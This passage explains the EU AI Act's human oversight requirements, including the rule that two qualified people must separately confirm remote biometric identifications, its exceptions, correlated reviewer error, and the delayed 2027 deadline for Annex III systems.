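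The Act also requires the organisation that uses a system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a guide, defines authority as the right to overrule the system without asking permission, and describes it as the most often missing of the three. These rules cover access to evidence, the power to stop the system and human responsibility in some detail, but are less specific about the standard for deciding that an output is wrong.

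The Act does rely on agreement for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate.

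According to its recitals, the Act requires a second person because a wrong match has serious consequences. Under the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The formula for joint error applies to them too, since two officers comparing the same pair of photographs can be misled by the same resemblance. The Act requires them to check separately but does not require anyone to measure how often both are wrong at once.

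People may still be more independent of each other than models are. In Kohli's study, the effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The annotators had an advantage because the reference answers came from a majority vote among 100 of them. But even if two agents were as independent as two people, their agreement wouldn't satisfy the rule, which requires natural persons with the authority to refuse. Agents could still compare the images first and point out differences for the two people to check.

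These requirements do not yet apply to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, Article 14 will not apply to most teams of agents that write ordinary software, so the organisations that run them will have to decide when a person must check the work.
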